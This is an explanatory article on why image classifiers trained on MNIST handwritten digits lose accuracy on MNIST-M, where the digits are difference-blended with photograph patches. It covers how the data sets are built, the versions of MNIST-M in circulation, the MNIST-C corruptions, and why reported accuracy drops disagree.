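# Why image classifiers lose accuracy when the background changes: MNIST, MNIST-M and related tests

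## Digit classifiers, test sets and changed backgrounds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled example pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a network can label nearly every new picture correctly when the pictures resemble its examples, yet mislabel a large share of pictures in which only the background differs.

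A network trained on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, classifies about 98 to 99 percent of new MNIST digits correctly. On MNIST-M, where the same digits are blended into patches of colour photographs, researchers have measured accuracies of roughly a third to three fifths for such networks.

### The MNIST digits

MNIST stands for "modified NIST", after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which collected the handwriting. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each with a label from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (background) to 255 (stroke). LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 0 as white paper and 255 as black ink, but most software displays higher numbers as brighter, so the digits usually appear as white strokes on black. They scaled every digit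 to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in the larger grid, which leaves an empty margin. The scaling smoothed the edges of the strokes, which made some pixels grey, but the rest of the background is black in all 70,000 images.

MNIST has ten classes of roughly equal size, so blind guessing scores about 10 percent. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results for each class, gets 88 percent. According to *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020), simple learning methods easily reach 97 to 98 percent and convolutional networks pass 99. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, cites an estimated human error rate of about 0.2 percent, though nobody had determined it for the whole test set. Some of the remaining errors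 involve ambiguous digits, since a hurried 4 can look exactly like a 9.

### How a small convolutional network reads a digit

The usual tool for MNIST is a small convolutional network. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described the classic one, LeNet-5. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of numbers called weights. A LeNet-5 filter covers 5 by 5 pixels. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, and adds the 25 products to one further number, the bias:

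r = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₅x₂₅

The result r is the filter's response at that position. The network repeats the sum at every position with the same weights, and the responses form a feature map. A feature is the pattern that a filter responds to, such as an edge or the end of a stroke.

A smaller filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take a grid of 3 by 3 weights with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, set the bias to 0, and count black as 0 and white as 1. On plain black the response is 0. Where the left column lies on black and the right column on white, as at the left edge of a thick white stroke, the response is 3. At the stroke's right edge it is −3. Most current networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive responses and sets negative ones to zero. This filter therefore marks left edges of white strokes and outputs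 nothing at right edges, for which the network needs another filter. (LeNet-5 is older and used a smooth S-shaped function at this point, which squeezes large responses but does not delete negative ones.)

LeNet-5 has six filters in its first layer and produces six feature maps. The next layer averages each map over 2-by-2 blocks, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less. Another layer of filters then combines features from these coarser maps. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, which has the end of a roughly horizontal line at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical line lower down. The exact positions of these features are irrelevant, and relying on them would do harm because people write sevens differently. The last layers combine all the features into ten scores, one per digit, and the network outputs the digit with the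 best score.

Training, rather than a person, sets the filters and nearly all the other adjustable numbers in the network. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 of these numbers. The network classifies a training image, and a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the correct label. Calculus then gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight a little that way. LeNet-5 went through the 60,000 training images twenty times, and its error on the test images settled at 0.95 percent after about ten passes.

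The training loss depends only on the training images. When black is coded as 0, a filter positioned entirely over MNIST background multiplies all its weights by zero, so its response equals its bias whatever the weights are. The loss does not depend on how the same filter would respond to a patch of photographed grass, so two networks could respond very differently to grass and still have exactly the same loss.

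### What an ordinary test set measures

Researchers usually check a trained classifier on a test set, which contains images from the same collection that were not used in training. This works well for detecting a network that has only memorized its examples. The makers of MNIST assembled 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from the NIST archive and used them to check the official test set. A version of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST misread 0.82 percent of the official test digits and 1.08 percent of the recovered ones. The gap of about a quarter of a percentage point is reassuringly small, given that researchers had been comparing methods on the same 10,000 images for twenty-five years.

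But the 50,000 recovered digits are also white on black, so adding more of them would only make the estimate of accuracy on such digits more precise. A classifier that works on any background and one that works only on black might get identical MNIST scores.

MNIST was created in response to a problem of this sort. NIST had run a competition in which the training digits came from paid census workers and the test digits from high school students, who wrote less carefully. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates below 1 percent on digits they had held back from the training data, and were distressed to do much worse on the official test. LeCun's group then mixed the two collections so that both census workers and students contributed to the training and test sets, with no writer in both. This was sensible for comparing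 learning methods, but it also removed the difference between training and test writers that had raised the competitors' error rates.

When a classifier is trained on data from one distribution and tested on data from another, researchers call the first the source data and the second the target data. In the competition, the census workers' digits were the source and the students' digits were the target. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target. It describes source and target as two distributions over pairs (x, y) of an image and its label. The target error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y when the pair comes from the target distribution. An ordinary test set estimates the same probability for pairs from the source distribution.

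A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training images and the one that produced the test images. New writers, new scanners and new backgrounds are all examples. Knowing that a shift has occurred is not enough to predict a classifier's accuracy on the test images. Its error on the training distribution helps only if we also assume something about how the two distributions are related.

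### Unseen backgrounds and background shortcuts

A change of background can hurt a classifier in two quite different situations, and much of the confusion about MNIST-M comes from running them together. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, separate them by dividing the properties of an image into relevant ones, which determine the label, and irrelevant ones such as the background. Write b for the background and y for the label. The probability of seeing them together is

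P(b, y) = P(b) × P(y | b)

where P(b) is how often each background occurs and P(y | b) is how often each label occurs given that background. Either factor can change between training and testing.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs taken in four settings: in a cage, at home, on grass and on snow. Suppose that all the training photographs of both animals were taken at home, and the classifier then has to label animals on grass. The home background did not distinguish cats from dogs, and grass is new to the classifier. This is unseen background variation, which is a change in P(b).

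Suppose that the training cats are all in cages or at home and the dogs are all on grass or snow. Grass then predicts the label "dog". A network that relies on grass will do well on every test set collected the same way, but will fail on photographs of cats on grass. This is a background shortcut. The classifier used the background because it predicted the label in training, but P(y | b) has since changed and that relationship no longer holds.

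The background gives no information about the digit in either MNIST or MNIST-M. In MNIST it is always black, and in MNIST-M it comes from photograph patches that Ganin and colleagues cut out at random before taking the difference between patch and digit. The common explanation that a failing classifier learned the background instead of the object cannot apply, in its usual sense, to a network trained on MNIST, because a network that used only the background would have reached about 10 percent accuracy in training.

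MNIST is easy to alter so that the background helps predict the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment in which the training digits 0 to 4 were inverted to black on white, while 5 to 9 stayed white on black. The network was then tested on all ten digits in both versions. It consistently classified digits on white as 0 to 4 and digits on black as 5 to 9. Shape affected only which digit it chose within each group, so most 4s on black were classified as 9s and most 3s on black as 5s. The network relied on background colour even though shape is nearly enough for even a linear classifier to separate the MNIST digits.

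The two situations also produce different scores. Hu and colleagues tested five networks on coloured MNIST digits, where the irrelevant property was the digit's colour rather than the background. When the test digits came in colours absent from training, average accuracy was 37.9 percent, against 93.9 percent on held-out digits in the training colours. When colour had predicted the digit in training and the link then changed, accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 0.3 percent. Guessing would have scored about 10 percent. A network can score that far below guessing only if it uses a cue that reliably points to wrong answers, as a colour shortcut does once the link changes. The 37.9 percent score looks more like the result of impaired shape recognition, with much of that ability intact.

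Variation absent from the training data can still reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues copied the same 1,000 digits in four colours and trained ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network than LeNet-5, on the red copy only. It scored 98.9 percent on red digits, 27.1 on yellow, 11.6 on green and 9.1 on blue, where guessing would score about 10. Training on the full MNIST set in red raised the blue score to 85.8 percent, so more examples helped a great deal even though they were all red.

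Hu and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a "marginal spurious correlation", meaning that they used colour to tell digits apart although colour and digit were unrelated in training. This conclusion may be too strong, because a network can depend on colour without using it as evidence for any particular digit. For example, its filters may have been fitted to red strokes and respond wrongly to blue ones. Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations, either here or for MNIST-M.

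Ganin and colleagues judge the MNIST-M task "only slightly harder" than the original for people, with the digits still clearly distinguishable. They did not test this with human readers, but their judgment is hard to dispute after looking at a few of the images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected about 83,000 human responses to photographs degraded in twelve ways, and found people more robust than three well-known networks to nearly all of the changes. Networks trained on one kind of distortion outperformed people on that kind but did extremely poorly on others.

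People read MNIST-M digits almost as easily as MNIST digits, but a network trained on MNIST is much less accurate on MNIST-M. This happens even though the digit shapes are the same and MNIST's black background contains no information about which digit is shown.

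## How test sets with altered backgrounds are built

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors* (2007), Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds of noise or photographs, seven years before MNIST-M appeared. They wanted to compare learning methods on problems harder than plain MNIST but simpler than pictures of real scenes.

Larochelle and colleagues took digits from MNIST, altered the images and kept the labels. For one set, they gave every background pixel a random value from 0 to 255. For another, they used a random patch of a black-and-white picture as the background for each digit. The patches came from 20 pictures downloaded from the internet, and they threw out any patch with little variation in brightness, such as clear sky. They also made sets of digits rotated by random angles, with and without picture backgrounds.

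Each set had 10,000 training images, 2,000 images for choosing settings and 50,000 test images, all with the same kind of background. A classifier tested on photo backgrounds had therefore also been trained on them, so there was no distribution shift. The error rates measure how hard the altered digits are to learn, not how well a classifier trained only on black backgrounds would recognize them.

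| Images used in training and testing | Support vector machine: error (%) | Shallow network: error (%) | Deep belief network: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MNIST | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.11 |
| Random-noise background | 14.58 | 20.04 | 6.73 |
| Photo background | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.31 |
| Photo background, rotated digit | 32.62 | 42.17 | 28.51 |

The support vector machine labels an image by comparing it with selected training images. The shallow network has one layer between input and output. The deep belief network has three, and their initial weights come from a first round of training without labels. None of these methods is convolutional, and they were trained on only a sixth of the usual MNIST training images, which helps explain the errors of 3 to 5 percent on plain digits.

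Photographic backgrounds reduced accuracy more than noise did. Larochelle and colleagues suspected that correlation between neighbouring pixels was the cause. In a photograph, a bright pixel usually has bright neighbours, whereas in pure noise a pixel's brightness is unrelated to that of its neighbours. They tested this with six more sets of digits on artificial noise, raising the correlation from set to set. Each background pixel was equally likely to have any brightness in all six sets, so only the relation between neighbours changed. All three methods they tested made more errors as the correlation rose. A likely reason is that correlated noise forms blobs and edges about as wide as a pen stroke, while pure noise averages out over a few pixels.

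### Building an MNIST-M image

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced MNIST-M for a setup in which all the labelled training digits are plain MNIST. Its backgrounds come from BSDS500, a collection of 500 photographs that researchers usually use to test programs that divide a picture into regions.

To make one image, pick an MNIST digit and copy its grey values into three channels: red, green and blue. Then cut a patch of the same size from a random place in a random photograph. Finally, subtract one from the other at every pixel, in each channel separately, and drop any minus sign:

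output(i, j, k) = |digit(i, j, k) − patch(i, j, k)|

Here i and j give the position of the pixel and k gives the channel. This operation is difference blending.

Where the digit image is black, its value is 0 and the output is just the patch value p. Where the stroke is fully white, its value is 255 and the output is 255 − p, as in a photographic negative. If the patch has the same value under the stroke and beside it, the contrast between stroke and background is

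(255 − p) − p = 255 − 2p

| Patch value p | Background | Stroke | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 255 | +255 |
| 40 | 40 | 215 | +175 |
| 127 | 127 | 128 | +1 |
| 200 | 200 | 55 | −145 |
| 255 | 255 | 0 | −255 |

A fully white stroke in MNIST always has a contrast of +255. In MNIST-M, the contrast in each colour channel depends on the patch value p. Its sign, called the contrast polarity, shows whether the stroke is brighter or darker than its surroundings, and it reverses once p passes 127. Near that value, the stroke is almost invisible in that channel. If patch values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, the polarity would be reversed half the time, and the average size of the contrast would be about half that in MNIST. These are rough estimates because values in real photographs are less evenly spread.

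The 3-by-3 filter described earlier gave +3 at the left edge of a thick white stroke on black. At the same edge, it gives about +2.1 when the background patch has a value of 40 and about −1.7 when the value is 200. The ReLU turns the −1.7 into 0, so on the brighter patch the filter responds to the stroke's right edge instead of its left.

The contrast between stroke and background can also differ between colour channels. On an orange patch with red 200, green 127 and blue 40, the stroke comes out with red 55, green 128 and blue 215, so it is darker than the background in red, almost identical in green and brighter in blue. A person sees a blue digit on orange, but a grey copy of the picture would show hardly any digit, because the channels average 122 for the background and 133 for the stroke. A network that accepts colour images needs three channels in training too, so the grey MNIST values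 are usually copied into all three, as *Direct domain adaptation through reciprocal linear transformations* (2021) does. The channels are then identical in every training image, and the training loss does not depend on how the network treats differences between them, including those that make the blue digit visible.

Most patches also vary in brightness. If the patch has the value p₁ under the stroke and p₂ just beside it, the contrast at that edge is 255 − p₁ − p₂. A stroke that crosses from a dark part of the photograph into a bright part can therefore change from light on dark to dark on light. Inverting the whole image would not repair such a digit, because it would only swap which part has MNIST's light-on-dark polarity.

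Ganin and colleagues describe the operation as inverting the photograph's pixels wherever the digit has a pixel. This description is exact only for stroke pixels of 255. MNIST strokes also have grey edges, and an edge pixel of 127 on a patch value of 127 gives 0, which is black, rather than the inverted value of 128. On a mid-grey patch, the body of the stroke may therefore disappear while a thin dark outline remains.

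Difference blending preserves the digit's shape, position and label but changes the texture and colour of both the background and the stroke. It also changes the size and polarity of the contrast, and the mean brightness of an image that used to be mostly black. A drop in accuracy on MNIST-M therefore can't be attributed to the background alone. Ganin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to both the background and the strokes, because neither is constant any more. To address polarity, *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) randomly inverts MNIST digits during training, which it does for none of its other data sets.

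The photographic tests Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 paste an object onto a new scene, which changes less because the object keeps its own pixels. The *mnist+context dataset* places MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an adjustable transparency that lets the background show through the stroke. Colored MNIST and textured shiftMNIST, unlike MNIST-M, contain a shortcut, because their makers deliberately tied colour or texture to the digit.

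### Different data sets called MNIST-M

Anyone with MNIST and BSDS500 can make a version of MNIST-M in a few minutes. Several people have made their own, so results reported for MNIST-M may come from different images.

The original release is a compressed file named mnist_m.tar.gz. The pytorch_adapt documentation for *MNISTM*, a program that loads this file, includes a check for exactly 59,001 training images and 9,001 test images. Descriptions of MNIST-M often give 90,001 test images, almost certainly a typo for 9,001, since MNIST has only 70,000 digits in total. *Direct domain adaptation through reciprocal linear transformations* rounds the counts to 59,000 and 9,000. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) instead gives 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the same as MNIST. Those counts would fit a re-creation of MNIST-M but don't match the original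 release.

One re-creation is a script by the GitHub user sjchoi86. It takes patches only from the BSDS500 training photographs and keeps plain patches, which Larochelle and colleagues threw out. More importantly, it sets every digit pixel above 0 to 255 before blending. Faint grey pixels at the edges of strokes become fully white, so strokes get thicker and small gaps can close. This also removes the dark outlines that the grey edges would have produced on mid-grey patches.

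The same script also sets the grey pixels of the plain MNIST digits to 255, so the strokes are equally thick in its training and test images. Anyone who uses only the re-created test images and trains on ordinary MNIST changes the stroke width as well as the background, probably without noticing.

Re-creations of MNIST-M also circulate under its name. pytorch-ada's *Source code for ada.datasets.dataset_mnistm*, from another library for domain adaptation, downloads a version called keras_mnistm and takes the labels from MNIST. That works only if the images match MNIST in number and order, so it would fail with the 59,001 images in the original release. After the download link for keras_mnistm stopped working, somebody uploaded the file again as *Modified MNIST* (2021) and described it as the data set from Ganin and colleagues' paper. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks in Tensorflow*,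 pumpikano is more open, telling users to generate their own images with a script and calling the result a synthetic data set.

The papers that introduced MNIST-M report different accuracies for a network trained and tested on it. Ganin and Lempitsky report 98.91 percent, while Ganin and colleagues later report 95.96 percent. The second error rate is nearly four times the first, although both papers give the same blending formula and the same source of photographs. Either the images or the training may have changed between the papers. Both scores show that a small convolutional network can recognize the blended digits if it is trained on such images.

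### Other digit collections

Researchers seldom test on MNIST-M alone. They usually add three other collections, which differ from MNIST in other ways.

USPS consists of 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of handwritten digits from American mail. According to the Wikipedia article *MNIST database*, the mail passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and two people who read the test digits had an average error rate of 2.5 percent. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Deep Networks with Cross-Grafted Stacks* (2019) gives the image size as 16 by 16 pixels and treats MNIST and USPS as having different contents but the same background. A network trained on MNIST that does badly on USPS must therefore have trouble with something other than the background, such as the handwriting or the coarser image.

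SVHN contains digits cropped from Google's street photographs. Its web page, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 easier extra digits. In the version that resembles MNIST, each image is 32 by 32 pixels with one digit in the centre, but parts of neighbouring digits often appear at the sides. A classifier therefore has to identify which digit to read, which is never necessary in MNIST.

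The synthetic set, SYN, imitates SVHN. Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 images of one- to three-digit numbers from Windows fonts, varying the position, orientation, blur, and stroke and background colours. They chose the amount of variation by hand to resemble SVHN. They consider the structured clutter behind real house numbers to be the biggest remaining difference. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses 479,400 of the synthetic images for training.

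Of the four, only MNIST-M keeps the original MNIST digits. When a network trained on MNIST does worse on SVHN than on MNIST-M, the extra errors could come from printed shapes, blur, neighbouring digits or clutter, and the scores alone do not show which.

### Two ways to train and test on the digit sets

Ganin and colleagues built MNIST-M for domain adaptation, which means training on labelled source data together with target data that usually has no labels. In their experiments, half of the images in each training step were labelled MNIST digits and the other half were unlabelled MNIST-M images. Domain generalization is stricter because the model must learn to be accurate on target data without any access to that data. Researchers have settled on two main protocols for testing it with digits.

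In the single-source protocol, researchers train the network on 10,000 MNIST images and test it on MNIST-M, SVHN, SYN and USPS. They enlarge all the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copy grey values into three channels so that one network can process them all. In *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) call training on one source the worst case and note that privacy restrictions can leave people with data from a single source. The limit of 10,000 images probably affects the results, as the number of training images did in Hu and colleagues' experiment with red digits, so scores from this protocol may not be comparable with scores from networks trained on all 60,000 images.

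In the leave-one-out protocol, the network trains on three digit sets and is tested on a fourth. The four sets are usually MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN, and each serves as the test set once. When MNIST-M is the test set, the training data lacks difference blending but already includes varied, coloured backgrounds and dark digits on light backgrounds, because SVHN and SYN contain both. A high score on MNIST-M is therefore much weaker evidence that the network can handle unfamiliar backgrounds than the same score would be after training only on white-on-black digits.

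Experiments with the same source and target datasets can still use different protocols. For MNIST and USPS, *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* describes one protocol with 2,000 MNIST and 1,800 USPS training images and another with all the training images from both datasets.

### MNIST-C: fifteen other changes

The background is only one of many things that vary little in MNIST. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested more of them by altering the MNIST test digits in 15 ways. They chose these from 31 alterations, or corruptions, used in earlier research. Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of existing networks, leave the digit recognizable to people, resemble something that could happen in practice, and cause a kind of failure that the others did not.

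Mu and Gilmer also adjusted the strength of each corruption so that it lowered accuracy but left the digit legible, judging legibility by eye. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on the strengths they chose. The table gives the accuracy of a simple convolutional network that was trained on ordinary MNIST and scored 99.22 percent on unaltered test digits.

| Corruption | Effect on the image | Accuracy (%) |
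|---|---|---|
| Translate | Shifts the digit | 56.33 |
| Canny edges | Replaces the digit with detected edges | 67.17 |
| Stripe | Inverts a vertical band in the centre | 91.47 |
| Fog | Adds an uneven haze | 91.68 |
| Zigzag | Draws zigzag lines over the image | 91.79 |
| Motion blur | Blurs along a line | 93.67 |
| Rotate | Turns the digit | 93.73 |
| Glass blur | Shuffles nearby pixels | 94.01 |
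| Impulse noise | Adds random noise | 95.20 |
| Scale | Changes the digit's size | 96.01 |
| Brightness | Brightens the image | 97.32 |
| Shear | Slants the digit | 97.68 |
| Spatter | Covers small regions with blotches | 97.76 |
| Dotted line | Draws dotted lines over the image | 98.09 |
| Shot noise | Adds random noise | 98.26 |

Mu and Gilmer report a mean accuracy of 91.21 percent, which includes the unaltered digits. Accuracy on the 15 corruptions alone averages 90.68 percent, so the error rate rises from 0.78 percent on unaltered digits to 9.32 percent on corrupted ones, about twelve times as high. Translation and edge detection account for more than half of the added errors. Without these two corruptions, the average accuracy is about 95 percent.

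Of the corruptions in MNIST-C, moving the digit reduces accuracy most, although it leaves the background entirely black. The digit's position, like the background, was nearly constant in training. The corruptions that alter the background reduce accuracy much less than MNIST-M does, but they are also milder, and none uses photographs or colour. Inverting the whole image was among the 31 candidate corruptions but not the final 15, so the stripe is the closest MNIST-C comes to reversed polarity.

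When Mu and Gilmer trained the network further on each corruption in turn and tested it on the same one, nearly every score was above 98.5 percent. But when they trained it on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 percent. The effect varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.33 to 87.39 percent, but on striped digits it fell from 91.47 to 75.36 percent, so training on many corruptions can evidently make a network less accurate on one left out of training.

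Training against adversarial examples, images with tiny changes calculated to cause errors, did not help either. Three networks trained this way had more than twice the ordinary network's error rate on MNIST-C. On brightened digits they scored 44.64, 10.36 and 31.03 percent, while the ordinary network scored 97.32. Mu and Gilmer point to earlier work that found one of these networks resists tiny changes by thresholding pixel values at about half of full brightness. This works well when nearly every pixel is close to black or white, but the network would treat a background bright enough to cross the threshold as part of the digit.

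## How large the drop from MNIST to MNIST-M is

Ganin and Lempitsky made the first measurement when they introduced MNIST-M. They trained a small network on MNIST alone and tested it on the blended digits. Its accuracy without any adaptation to the target data, called source-only accuracy, was 57.49 percent in the preprint and 52.25 percent in the published conference version. Ganin and colleagues repeat the lower figure in their longer article. They do not explain the change in any version.

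In the same revision, the accuracy of a network trained on labelled MNIST-M images fell by about three points. A harder set of blended images could explain both declines. But source-only accuracy from SVHN to MNIST also fell, from 59.19 to 54.90 percent, and neither dataset was made for the paper. So something about the training or testing probably changed too, even though the versions describe nearly the same network and training schedule.

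### Reported accuracies

*Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports 63.6 percent accuracy on MNIST-M, compared with an earlier published figure of 56.6 percent. It notes that its baselines differ from those in previous work. *Model Adaptation* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) reports 54.2 percent for one network and 50.3 percent for a smaller one.

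The lowest figures come from code projects. The pytorch-ada documentation gives 34.0 percent, averaged over five runs. Chakradhar Rangi's *Beyond Black and White*, an undated project page, gives about 43 percent.

| Report | Network and images | Trained on MNIST, tested on MNIST-M (%) | Trained and tested on MNIST-M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganin and Lempitsky, preprint (2014) | Two convolutional layers; mean subtracted from images | 57.49 | 98.91 |
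| Ganin and colleagues (2015) | Same description | 52.25 | 95.96 |
| *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) | Same classifier for all methods compared | 63.6 | 96.4 |
| Single-source protocol (2018) | Two convolutional layers; 10,000 training digits, 32 by 32 pixels, three channels | 54.8 ± 2.1 | – |
| Li and colleagues (2020) | Larger convolutional network; 32 by 32 pixels, three channels | 54.2 ± 0.9 | – |
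| Li and colleagues (2020) | Smaller network similar to LeNet | 50.3 ± 0.7 | – |
| *Beyond Black and White* (undated) | "Standard" convolutional network | about 43 | – |
| pytorch-ada (undated) | Three convolutional and three fully connected layers | 34.0 ± 1.7 | – |

Apart from the single-source protocol, these networks presumably had the whole MNIST training set.

*Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation* (2016) gives 52.2 percent, but this is probably not an independent measurement. The paper used a re-created MNIST-M, because the original was not available from its makers, and reports the same performance as the original paper. Its source-only accuracies are 0.522 for MNIST to MNIST-M and 0.549 for SVHN to MNIST, which are the published 0.5225 and 0.5490 without the last digit. The two adapted accuracies match in the same way. Four such matches would be unlikely with a new data set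 and new training runs, so the table most likely reprints the older numbers.

A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images gets 96 to 99 percent, which Ganin and colleagues treat as an upper bound for adaptation methods. Published values for this bound differ. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) attributes a source-only accuracy of 56.6 percent and an upper bound of 98.7 percent to a single paper, whereas *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* lists the same source-only accuracy with an upper bound of 95.9 percent. The 95.9 is probably Ganin and colleagues' 95.96, taken from a different paper than the 56.6.

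Many of these reports give no accuracy on MNIST itself, so the drop has to be estimated by assuming that the network scored about 99 percent there. The source-only network in pytorch-ada scored only 89.0 percent on MNIST, about what a linear classifier gets, and 34.0 percent on MNIST-M. Its drop was therefore 55 points, not the 65 that the assumption would give. If Ganin and colleagues' network scored 99 percent on MNIST, its 52.25 percent on MNIST-M was a drop of about 47 points. The two drops would then differ by about 8 points, although the MNIST-M accuracies differ by about 18.

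In the single-source protocol, the networks that scored 54.8 percent on MNIST-M scored 78.9 on USPS, 40.6 on the synthetic digits and 28.3 on SVHN. Accuracy therefore fell less with the new writers and coarser scans of USPS than with the difference blending of MNIST-M, and it fell most with the street photographs of SVHN. The pytorch-ada results have the same order, with 94.2 percent on USPS, 34.0 on MNIST-M and 16.4 on SVHN.

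### Why the reports disagree

Chance in the choice of test images explains very little. With 9,001 test images and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 9,001) ≈ 0.005

or about half a percentage point. The random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, matters somewhat more. Where the table gives a spread over repeated runs, it is between 0.7 and 2.1 points. That could account for the difference between 54.2 and 54.8, but hardly for the difference between 34.0 and 63.6.

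Li and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of network size. Their larger network beat the smaller one by 3.9 points on MNIST-M and by 7 to 15 points on the three other digit tasks they tried with both. Network size therefore has an effect, although the comparison doesn't separate the number of weights from other differences in design.

Ganin and colleagues incidentally tested another possible cause. After training, they replaced the network's last layer with a linear support vector machine so that every method they compared would end in the same kind of classifier. Accuracy on the target data stayed about the same.

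The remaining explanations are conjecture because these reports do not vary one setting while holding the rest fixed, but there are good reasons to suspect that several are correct.

pytorch-ada used the same network design, batch size and number of passes through the data for all its digit experiments. Its source-only network scored 99.2 percent on MNIST when the target was USPS, 91.6 percent when it was SVHN and 89.0 percent when it was MNIST-M. That network was trained without target data, so the choice of target should not affect its MNIST accuracy. The likely cause is how the program makes grey and coloured images compatible, because USPS is grey and the other two targets are in colour. The network design was adequate, since one of the library's adaptation methods reached 98.7 percent on MNIST in the MNIST-M experiment.

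Copying the grey values into three channels, as *Direct domain adaptation through reciprocal linear transformations* does, has a side effect of its own. For one pixel position, a first-layer filter has a weight for each channel and adds

w_R x_R + w_G x_G + w_B x_B

to its response. If all three channels contain the same value x, this is just (w_R + w_G + w_B)x. The loss then has the same slope with respect to each of the three weights, so ordinary training moves them by equal amounts. The differences between them stay at their random starting values, unless the training method also shrinks all weights towards zero. On a coloured MNIST-M image, those leftover differences multiply real differences in colour, and the result is a contribution to the response that training never shaped. Turning MNIST-M grey would remove this contribution, but it would also nearly erase digits that differ from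 their background mainly in colour.

Programs usually normalize their input by subtracting an average pixel value from each image. Ganin and Lempitsky did this, but they do not specify whether MNIST and MNIST-M had separate averages. MNIST pixels average about 33 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose MNIST-M pixels average 115. Subtracting 33 from both sets turns MNIST's black background into −33 and a typical MNIST-M background of 115 into 82, a difference of 115. Subtracting each set's own average gives −33 and 0, a difference of only 33.

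Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's response by c times the sum of its weights. The edge filter described earlier has weights that sum to zero, so its response does not change. The response of a filter that averages the brightness of a patch changes by c. The effect of normalization therefore depends on which filters training produced.

**Batch normalization.** Many newer networks also rescale responses inside the network. A batch-normalization layer replaces a response r with

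z = (r − μ)/σ

before applying a further learned scaling, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature. During training, the layer calculates them from the current batch of images. At test time, it normally uses stored averages from training.

If a feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on MNIST, and its mean rises to 1.2 on MNIST-M, normalizing with the values stored from MNIST gives an average MNIST-M response of 2. Recalculating the values from MNIST-M images makes the average 0, which is what the later layers received on average during training. A programmer who forgets to switch the network to test mode also gets the second result. Strictly speaking, that score is no longer source-only, because it uses unlabelled target images. Ganin and Lempitsky's network had no batch normalization layers, so this effect cannot explain why their own figures changed.

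After a network reaches almost zero loss on MNIST, its weights can keep changing in ways that affect only unfamiliar images. Two researchers who stop training at different points could therefore get nearly equal MNIST scores but different MNIST-M scores. Ganin and Lempitsky tuned their learning-rate schedule for convergence and low error on the source data, which is compatible with a source-only test. Choosing the training pass with the best MNIST-M score would make the test no longer source-only, because it requires target labels. *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* acknowledges that there was no generally applicable way to choose such settings for unsupervised adaptation.

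Re-created versions of MNIST-M can have thicker strokes or different photo patches from the original release. Running the same trained network on the original and on several re-creations would take little work and would show how much of the disagreement between reported drops comes from the images.

### What a fall from 98 to 38 percent means

The size of the drop from MNIST to MNIST-M varies. People sometimes quote a fall from about 98 to about 38 percent as if it applied to MNIST-M in general, but none of the measurements above is the source of those numbers. The 38 percent lies between the pytorch-ada and Rangi results, so it is a believable score for some network, but it is well below the figures in the research papers.

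The network misclassifies 2 in 100 images on MNIST and 62 in 100 on MNIST-M, which is 31 times as many. This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in MNIST accuracy. If the network had scored 99 percent on MNIST instead of 98, the ratio would be 62, even with the same performance on MNIST-M.

The score can also be corrected for lucky guesses. Suppose that the network reads a fraction k of the images correctly and guesses evenly among the ten digits on the rest. Its accuracy a is then

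a = k + (1 − k)/10

which gives

k = (a − 0.1)/0.9

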